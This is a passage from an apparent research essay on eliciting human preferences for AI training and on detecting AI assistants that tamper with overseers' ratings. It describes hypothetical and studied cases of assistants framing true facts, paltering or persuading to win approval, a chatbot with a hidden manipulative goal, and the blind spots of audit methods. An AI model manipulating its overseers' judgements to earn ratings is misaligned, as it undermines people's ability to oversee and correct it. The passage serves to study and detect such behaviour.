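We can apply the 57 per cent figure to everyone only if people's preferences are unrelated to whether they follow the frame, an assumption Goldin and Reck call *consistency independence*. They examined this assumption with data from a company that switched its pension plan from opt-in to opt-out. Enrolment was 49 per cent under opt-in and 86 per cent under opt-out. By the same calculation, 63 per cent of employees were consistent, and 78 per cent of these preferred to enrol.

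When Goldin and Reck divided employees by pay, age, sex and race, groups with more consistent choosers also showed a stronger preference for enrolling, so the assumption probably fails. After adjusting for these characteristics, they estimated that 71 per cent of the inconsistent employees preferred to enrol. In another model, where people stay with the default if they have little to gain by switching, the estimate was 56 per cent. The observed choices fit both models, so the right estimate depends on why people follow the default. The assumption may also fail for AI feedback, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters gave lower harm ratings.

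If the people who follow the frame are constructing their preferences, they may have no hidden preference to estimate. Goldin and Reck accept that someone who thinks these people have no preference that should count can consider only the consistent choosers. This avoids the extra assumption but excludes people who find the question hard, perhaps because they see merit in both plans.

### What people would want after reflection

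Philosophers who defend *ideal-adviser* theories judge a person's choices by what a better-informed version of her would want for her. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that clear fluids would help him more. If he knew this, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids instead. The theory works well here because Lonnie's goal of feeling better doesn't change, and he is mistaken only about how to achieve it.

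Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to humanity as a whole in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone knows how to put such abstract principles into practice.

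A more basic objection is that the result may depend on how the person reflects. In 1988, the philosopher David Velleman argued that the same facts can produce different desires if a person takes them in through pictures instead of words. If so, giving someone all the facts doesn't determine what she will want.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, who considered two choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais:

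- $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.
- An 11 per cent chance of $500,000, or a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000.

Savage preferred the certain sum in the first choice and the larger prize in the second. Together, these answers violated his own theory of rational choice. He then imagined each choice as a draw from 100 lottery tickets. In each choice, 89 of the tickets pay the same whichever option he takes, so both choices come down to the other 11, which offer either $500,000 for certain or a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. Savage preferred the certain sum, so he decided his second answer had been a mistake.

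Savage could also have become consistent by changing his first answer. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think that his reflections led to the only correct solution. He found an answer he could accept, but someone else with the same initial preferences might think about the lotteries differently and settle on the opposite one.

Deliberative polls offer some evidence about how reflection changes opinions. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) reports a poll around New Haven, Connecticut, about expanding the airport and sharing tax revenue between towns. Half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed revenue sharing first, which helped the researchers separate the effect of the discussions from the effect of the rest of the event. Discussion barely changed opinions about the airport, a prominent local issue, but it changed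 opinions much more on revenue sharing, which few people had thought about.

Reflection therefore seems to change judgements most where they are least settled, which is also where a baseline is hardest to find. But a large change doesn't show that people have moved towards what they really want. When Democrats and Republicans moved closer together in the polls that Hewitt and colleagues used, they may have converged on views their shared briefing encouraged. To test this, researchers could give similar groups different briefings, each of which experts consider balanced, and see whether their opinions still converge.

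Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that better information cannot settle every conflict between earlier and later preferences. If someone's values drift, or she deliberately takes up a new way of life, her later preferences may be no better informed than her earlier ones. Yudkowsky's requirement of agreement avoids choosing between different results of reflection, but gives the AI no guidance where they differ. The requirement works much like Bernheim and Rangel's rule, but applies to ways of reflecting rather than frames.

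### Doing without a hidden preference

Infante and colleagues think economists who try to correct people's choices for bias are assuming an *inner rational agent*, a person with consistent preferences trapped inside an error-prone psychology. They test this assumption with Joe, a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control.

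SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much more he would enjoy the cake, but these facts don't determine how to weigh health against enjoyment. If reasoning doesn't settle the matter either, he makes no mistake by doing what Joe does and taking whichever item is at the front. So removing Joe's errors may not reveal a stable preference for either item. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more for the same electricity.

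*In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) rejects this criticism. As Sugden reports, Bernheim says his method corrects only a person's errors of fact or logic, not her direct judgements about what she wants. The philosopher Johanna Thoma also defends the method, arguing that we can start from a person's present interests and ask what well-informed reasoning would lead her to prefer. Sugden replies that a person's sense of what matters may depend on the context as much as her choices do. His reply is persuasive for trade-offs like the overseer's.

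Economists could still use a consistent ranking as a simplified model, without claiming that anyone actually has one. Infante and colleagues call this *regularisation*. Developers could likewise use a reward model's scores to summarise many conflicting judgements, but they could not treat a departure from those scores as proof that someone had corrupted an overseer's true preference.

Sugden's own alternative is the *opportunity criterion*, introduced in *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004). It judges economic arrangements by how much opportunity people have to get whatever they want at the time, whether or not their wants are consistent. He compares this to choosing a pension. A 30-year-old can see that a larger pension is better without knowing whether she will spend it on a cruise, on care or on a bequest.

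The criterion gives no value to a person's present wish to limit her own future choices. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden admits that some people want such limits, for example to resist an addiction, but considers these cases exceptional. In Carroll and colleagues' example, the criterion would favour giving Alice the junk food she had earlier told her assistant to refuse her. It also allows a lot of influence, because an assistant can sway someone's choice without removing any option. Sugden designed it for economic policy, where people choose mainly for themselves, whereas the clinic's overseer chooses partly for patients.

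Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose judging an AI by norms suited to its role. They point out that most RLHF ratings are already judgments of whether a reply is good of its kind, such as how well it follows instructions, and that raters need not want the reply for themselves. On this view, developers should treat ratings as evidence about a norm, such as harmlessness, rather than as what the AI should satisfy.

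The standard for a general-purpose assistant is the ideal of a good assistant, one that doesn't claim to know what a user wants when it is unsure. If her options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice without deciding for her which is best. It lets her values develop without manipulating or restricting them. We can often check whether an assistant behaved this way without knowing what its user would have preferred.

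However, this ideal includes not manipulating people, so it doesn't provide an independent definition of manipulation. People also disagree about what good assistance requires, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society has to decide collectively. If developers teach the norms by asking people to judge assistants' behaviour, those judgements may also be constructed in response to the order and wording of the questions. Still, people may find it easier to agree that an assistant should disclose a failed test than to agree on how much risk a clinic should accept.

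### One overseer and two true facts

Suppose the clinic's overseer has to choose between moving the records over one weekend and moving them slowly. Under the weekend plan, the old database will keep running for a month, and one record in twenty will need repair by hand. She chooses the weekend plan if she hears about the old database first and the slow one if she hears about the repairs first, though she understands both facts either way. The assistant mentions the old database first, and she chooses the weekend plan.

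| Standard | Which plan counts as her judgement | Whether the assistant did wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement across frames | Neither ranks above the other | No, since she got a plan she would choose in one of the frames |
| Consistent choosers | Unknown, unless her preference resembles theirs | The method measures the effect of the order but doesn't judge it |
| Reflection | The plan she would settle on, if every good way of reflecting leads to the same one | Possibly, if it led her away from that plan |
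| Opportunity | Whichever she chooses at the time | No, if she can still choose the slow plan |
| Role-based norms | The decision is hers | Yes, if a good assistant would have presented the facts differently |

The figures from consistent overseers are least useful for the person in this example, because she belongs to the 30 per cent who follow the frame. 57 per cent of consistent overseers choose one plan, but that doesn't make it 57 per cent likely that she secretly prefers it. Reflection might help if she hears the facts in both orders and waits a day. But if her final choice depends on which order she heard last, the reflection has only acted as another frame.

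Role-based norms are the most useful for judging the assistant. It had to mention one fact first. If it chose the order to make the plan easy to follow, it may have done nothing wrong. If it mentioned the month first because overseers approve more often when it does, it put approval ahead of helping her decide, even though everything it said was true. A good assistant that knew how much the order mattered could tell her so and invite her to consider the facts in the opposite order.

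The developers still don't know which plan to record as better. They could leave the comparison out of the training data, since neither plan ranks above the other in both orders. The clinic can't leave the question open, because it still has to move its records.

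## Detecting tampering with human overseers

Judging how an assistant treated an overseer requires knowing what the assistant did and what effect that had. The clinic's files contain a plan, a conversation and a rating of 8. To tell whether the assistant tampered with the rating, an auditor has to compare these records with something else, and the available methods differ in what they use.

| Method | What the auditor compares | What it can catch | What it can miss |
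|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency checks | An overseer's answers with her other answers | Unstable or careless judgements | A shift that affects all her answers |
| Known answers | Her approval with a verified solution | Approval of wrong outputs | A change in what she values |
| Independent judgement | Her rating with ratings from people informed another way | The average effect of the conversation | Whether the effect was bad |
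| Delayed judgement | Her rating now with her rating later | Effects that fade, or that outcomes expose | Influence that lasts |
| Tests on the agent | Its message when the rating is open with its message when the rating is fixed | Messages chosen for their effect on the rating | Habits left over from training |
| Rules on conduct | The agent's behaviour with a list or a set procedure | Banned tactics | Influence that breaks no rule |

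### Answers that agree with each other

The diagnostics that Ghafouri and colleagues propose, such as repeating or rewording an item, catch answers that vary when they shouldn't. But they can't detect a shift that affects all of a person's answers equally. An overseer who has come to trust the assistant might score every plan 2 points higher than she once would have and still pass these checks. An auditor can discover this only if somebody recorded the overseer's earlier scores.

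Asking people how confident they are in their answers may help a little in detecting tampering. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) secretly altered people's survey answers in Argentina, as *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* had done in Sweden. The Argentine participants were less confident about altered answers than about unaltered ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. Unlike the Swedish voters, they did not then change their voting intentions.

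A person's confidence is probably a worse guide when someone has argued them into a new view. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that had a hidden, harmful goal. Their confidence in the belief the chatbot targeted rose by about 11 points on a 100-point scale, whether or not an interface warned them about the manipulation.

Developers could also check the dataset as a whole for signs of tampering. When Wu trained reward models on partly reversed labels, statistical comparisons between models detected the damage even with 10 per cent of labels reversed, a level that barely affected ordinary accuracy scores. But these comparisons required several trained models or a dataset known to be clean, and developers often have neither. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting it changed the preferred reply in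 nearly half of the examples, yet people found it only by manual inspection, months after the release. If developers have kept ratings from before the overseers interacted with the assistant, those ratings could serve as the clean dataset.

### Approval compared with known answers

A developer can add items with verifiable solutions to the ordinary ones and check whether approval rises faster than accuracy. For example, two similar groups of overseers could judge an assistant's answers to the same 100 questions, one group before an update and the other after it.

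| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 61 |
| Answers the overseers approve | 65 | 78 |
| Wrong answers they approve | 15 of 40 | 25 of 39 |

One extra right answer can't explain 13 extra approvals. Wen and colleagues made this kind of comparison with their readers and programmers.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied it to shopping advice. Each of 200 participants had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask a chatbot about products whose features they couldn't see. A purchase scored −1 if the product failed the requirement and up to 1 if it met it, with the full point for the cheapest suitable product. Buying nothing scored 0. The researchers had trained one chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation and another on ratings given after a simulated purchase showed how the advice turned out. Language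 models supplied these training ratings, but the participants in the table are real people. They rated the service from 1 to 5, and buyers rated it again after learning whether the product met their requirement.

| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating | Later rating | Average purchase score | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

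Anyone who saw only the immediate ratings would have thought the chatbots equally good. The purchase scores showed a difference between them because the researchers had assigned the requirements and knew which products met them.

True statements can mislead, so checking each of an assistant's statements against the facts isn't enough. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised evaluators' satisfaction while increasing four kinds of misleading language, including paltering, or creating a false impression with true statements. For example, "95 per cent will transfer without manual repair" would be paltering if it left the clinic's overseer thinking that hardly any records needed work. The auditor can test for this by asking her how many of 10,000 records will need repair and checking whether she answers 500.

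Value questions are harder. A model from Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, helps to explain why. They treat a person's evaluation as a sum over all the features she cares about:

evaluation = sum of (how far she believes the feature is present × how much she values it)

In one example, evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. They were right to want the hand to grasp the ball, but they mistakenly believed it had.

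Suppose the clinic's overseer scores each plan by starting from 10 and subtracting 0.6 points for each per cent of records that need repair and 0.5 for each hour offline. A plan with 5 per cent repairs and 4 hours offline gets 10 − 3 − 2 = 5. If the assistant misleads her into expecting 1 per cent repairs, she gives it 10 − 0.6 − 2 = 7.4. She would also give it 7.4 if she knew the true figure but her values had changed so that she subtracted only 0.12 points for each per cent. Asking her what percentage of records need repair would expose the false belief but not the change in her values, because in the second case she would answer correctly. Lang and Forré's model can't represent that change because it assumes her values are fixed.

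If overseers approve more wrong programs after an update, a developer has some reason to worry about their value judgements too, since the assistant's confident style might affect both. But this is weak evidence, because a style that hides bugs may not change a person's tolerance of risk. An assistant could also be accurate on everything that can be checked, because training rewarded accuracy there, and still have learned to make overseers less worried about patient records.

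### The same facts by another route

For value judgements, the auditor can compare overseers who talked to the assistant with others who got the same facts another way, such as from a neutral summary. Keeping the facts the same is hard, because a conversation has room for many more claims than a short message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a study of British adults, found that conversations with GPT-4o moved political opinions 41 per cent more than a 200-word message by the same model. The figure was 52 per cent for GPT-4.5. The extra claims may explain part of this difference. Across the persuasion strategies compared in the study, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more movement on a 100-point scale.

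In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how much the volume of text matters. Their AI systems normally wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, and were more persuasive than elite debaters, even after the debaters practised against the AI. When the researchers limited the AI to about 51 words per reply and made it wait about a minute and a half, its effect fell by 4.2 points and it only matched the debaters.

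If the neutral summary omits most of what the assistant told people, the comparison will count useful information as the assistant's influence. If it includes everything, it repeats the assistant's errors, and the 2025 study found that the methods that made AI more persuasive also made its claims less accurate. The best compromise is probably to check the assistant's claims and include every relevant one that holds up. Both groups then have the assistant's true information, and the comparison still picks up the effect of anything false.

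The auditor also needs enough overseers. Researchers usually express the size of an effect as d, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, a difference of 0.8 points is d = 0.4 and requires about 98 overseers per group. A difference of 0.2 points is d = 0.1 and requires about 1,570. The researchers behind *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* planned for d = 0.35, where the formula gives 128, and settled on a minimum of 130 per group.

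An effect a quarter as large takes sixteen times as many people to find, yet training on many ratings may still reward it. Recording a rating before the conversation reduces the number of people needed. If earlier and later ratings correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier one multiplies the required number by 1 − 0.7², or 0.51, which brings 1,570 down to about 800. But people who have stated a view may feel committed to it. A clinic with one overseer can't supply even 98 people per group, so only developers and others with many raters can use this method.

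Suppose the auditor finds that overseers who talked to the assistant rate its plan 7.2 on average, and those who read the summary rate it 6.4. This difference doesn't show that anyone did wrong. The assistant may have raised the ratings with a reassuring tone, or by answering a question about allergy records that the summary didn't cover.

The result may not apply to other overseers either. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between participants in India and those in Britain or the United States. Ratings can also miss changes in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that talking to an AI increased the signing of real petitions by more than 10 percentage points in some cases, but the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not reliably the ones that changed behaviour most. An assistant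 might therefore make an overseer readier to approve a plan without changing her stated view of risk, so an audit should record what overseers do as well as how they rate.

### Asking again later

Waiting gives the pressure of a conversation time to fade. One month after participants in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect on their opinions remained. The shift in values that Rahman and colleagues measured receded within a single session.

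Whether the assistant's effect on a rating fades or lasts doesn't show whether it was manipulation or information, because people forget good reasons and can hold on to bad ones for years. If the clinic's overseer lowers her rating from 8 to 5 after a month, she may have recovered from the assistant's reassurance, or she may have forgotten that the old database keeps running. The auditor can partly separate these possibilities by asking her about the facts again. If she remembers the overlap and the repair rate and still says 5, forgetting those facts doesn't explain the change. The auditor should also ask overseers who never talked to the assistant to rate the plan twice, because ratings drift anyway.

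Delay is most useful for detecting tampering when people learn the outcome in the meantime, as Liang's shoppers did when they found out whether the product met their requirement. Like regret, it helps least when the influence has fully succeeded.

### Whether the agent chose its message for the rating

An auditor can also examine the assistant's reasons for choosing its words. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward and colleagues propose that an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had it been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would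 still start the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway.

More formally, let π be the policy the agent follows and π̂ an alternative. The agent intends an outcome if

expected score of π ≤ expected score of π̂ with the outcome held where π would have put it

The full definition allows several intended outcomes at once but requires the set of them to be as small as possible, which excludes side effects.

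Suppose two assistants each tell the clinic's overseer that 95 per cent of the records will transfer without manual repair. Each could have kept the technical report's wording, "One record in twenty will need repair by hand", and each loses 0.1 points for the effort of rewording it. The overseer rates the plan 8 after reading the success wording and 5 after reading the repair wording. Assistant A earns points equal to the overseer's rating. Assistant B earns 1 point for following the clinic's style guide by reporting the success rate, regardless of the overseer's rating.

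| Situation | Score for success wording | Score for repair wording | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, rating depends on the wording | 7.9 | 5 | Success |
| A, rating is 8 whatever it writes | 7.9 | 8 | Repair |
| B, rating depends on the wording | 0.9 | 0 | Success |
| B, rating is 8 whatever it writes | 0.9 | 0 | Success |

Assistant B sent the same message as Assistant A and raised the rating just as much, but only Assistant A intended to get the 8. The test doesn't require the overseer to have a true preference. The 8 and the 5 are only what she would say after each wording, and she could have made up both on the spot.

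Ward and colleagues also give a version that depends only on behaviour, so it can be used without knowing the agent's goals. An observer fixes the outcome in advance and checks whether the agent acts differently. They tried this on GPT-4 with a user who thought he was having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 gave advice about aspirin instead, which suggests it had intended to get him to seek help. A developer could similarly tell an assistant that the overseer's rating is already final and check whether its wording changes. Højmark and colleagues used a related method, changing what a model believed about its grader.

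Fixing one outcome in a prompt can also change other things that affect the model's answer. GPT-4 translated a French text containing instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the text with explosives until the user mentioned one, or that the mention made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

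An agent with two sufficient reasons is also easy to misjudge. Suppose a third assistant earns the overseer's rating plus 4 points for following the style guide. With the rating fixed at 8, it still prefers the success wording, by 11.9 points to 8. If it gets the 4 points whatever it writes, it also prefers the success wording, by 11.9 to 9. It switches to the repair wording, which then earns 12, only when both are guaranteed. Under the full definition, both outcomes are intended, but an auditor who fixed only the rating would conclude that the assistant didn't care about it. Ward and colleagues accept that testing every combination is infeasible.

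An assistant might legitimately seek a high rating by making its plan safer, so the auditor can instead test whether it intends to influence an intermediate step, such as the overseer's tolerance of risk. If the assistant would drop its reassuring phrases once her tolerance was certain to be high, it was using them to raise her tolerance, which is closer to what people mean by tampering. Somebody still has to decide which kinds of influence are objectionable, since an assistant that explains something well also intends to change what the overseer thinks.

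An assistant may learn in training to influence people without intending to. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Training rewarded the agent for getting the coin, but when experimenters put the coin in front of it, it kept running to the end. By the behavioural test, it had never intended to get the coin. A language model could likewise learn to quote success rates because overseers rewarded them, and keep quoting them when no rating is at stake. The test would detect no intent to influence overseers, but the model's wording would sway them as much as before. To catch this, a developer has to measure the effect on people or examine how training changed the model's wording.

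### Rules about conduct and the choice of question

Some rules apply regardless of the agent's intent or effect. The simplest is a list of forbidden tactics, such as false urgency or appeals to guilt. A reader can check a transcript against the list without knowing what the overseer would otherwise have preferred, but in practice readers disagree. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, two of the researchers labelled the tactics in 100 replies, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was between 0.35 and 0.49, where 1 is perfect. A language model's agreement with them was at most 0.11.

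The list of forbidden techniques may also leave out the most effective ones. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling the AI to provide facts and evidence made it more persuasive than any other strategy they tried, and appeals to people's moral values did worse than a plain instruction to persuade. No sensible rule would forbid giving facts, though one could require them to be accurate. Some laws add a condition about harm. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Applying that condition may again require a baseline.

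Disclosure leaves more of the judgement to the overseer. In the *DISARM* experiment, about half the participants saw a warning after the chatbot's third reply, followed by labels on its manipulative messages. Their beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal, compared with 15.3 points for people who saw no warning, a reduction of 78 per cent. However, the labels came from the chatbot's own plan, which recorded the tactic chosen for each reply. An outside auditor would have to infer the tactics from the text, a method the researchers had found unreliable. Every participant also talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether such warnings would make people reject an honest assistant's good advice.

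In principle, the most promising rule is to take the choice of elicitation procedure away from the agent. Someone else would set the questions, their wording and order, the rating scale and when the form appears, all before seeing the agent's output. This would stop the agent in the earlier example from asking its client for prices just because the long shot is easier to obtain. Timing matters too. Suppose the overseer rates a plan 7 on days when a trial run has gone well and 5 on other days, and half of the days are good. A form sent on a fixed schedule would get an average rating of 6, but an agent that chooses when to send it could get 7 every time without saying anything misleading.

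Fixing the elicitation procedure doesn't prevent an assistant from learning which plans and phrases score well under it, and it doesn't show that the procedure is good. Developers could randomly assign overseers to two or more procedures, which would show how much the ratings depend on the procedure and prevent the assistant from choosing it. They would still need a policy for cases where the procedures produce conflicting ratings.

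Wu suggests several procedures that might be more robust, including one that requires people to state their criteria before they make a judgement. Before the assistant shows her a plan, the clinic's overseer could write down how many hours of disruption she would accept to avoid one damaged record. Even if she constructed that figure on the spot, the plan can't have influenced it, and the auditor would have a dated note to compare with her later rating. The note is less useful if she has already worked with the assistant for six months.
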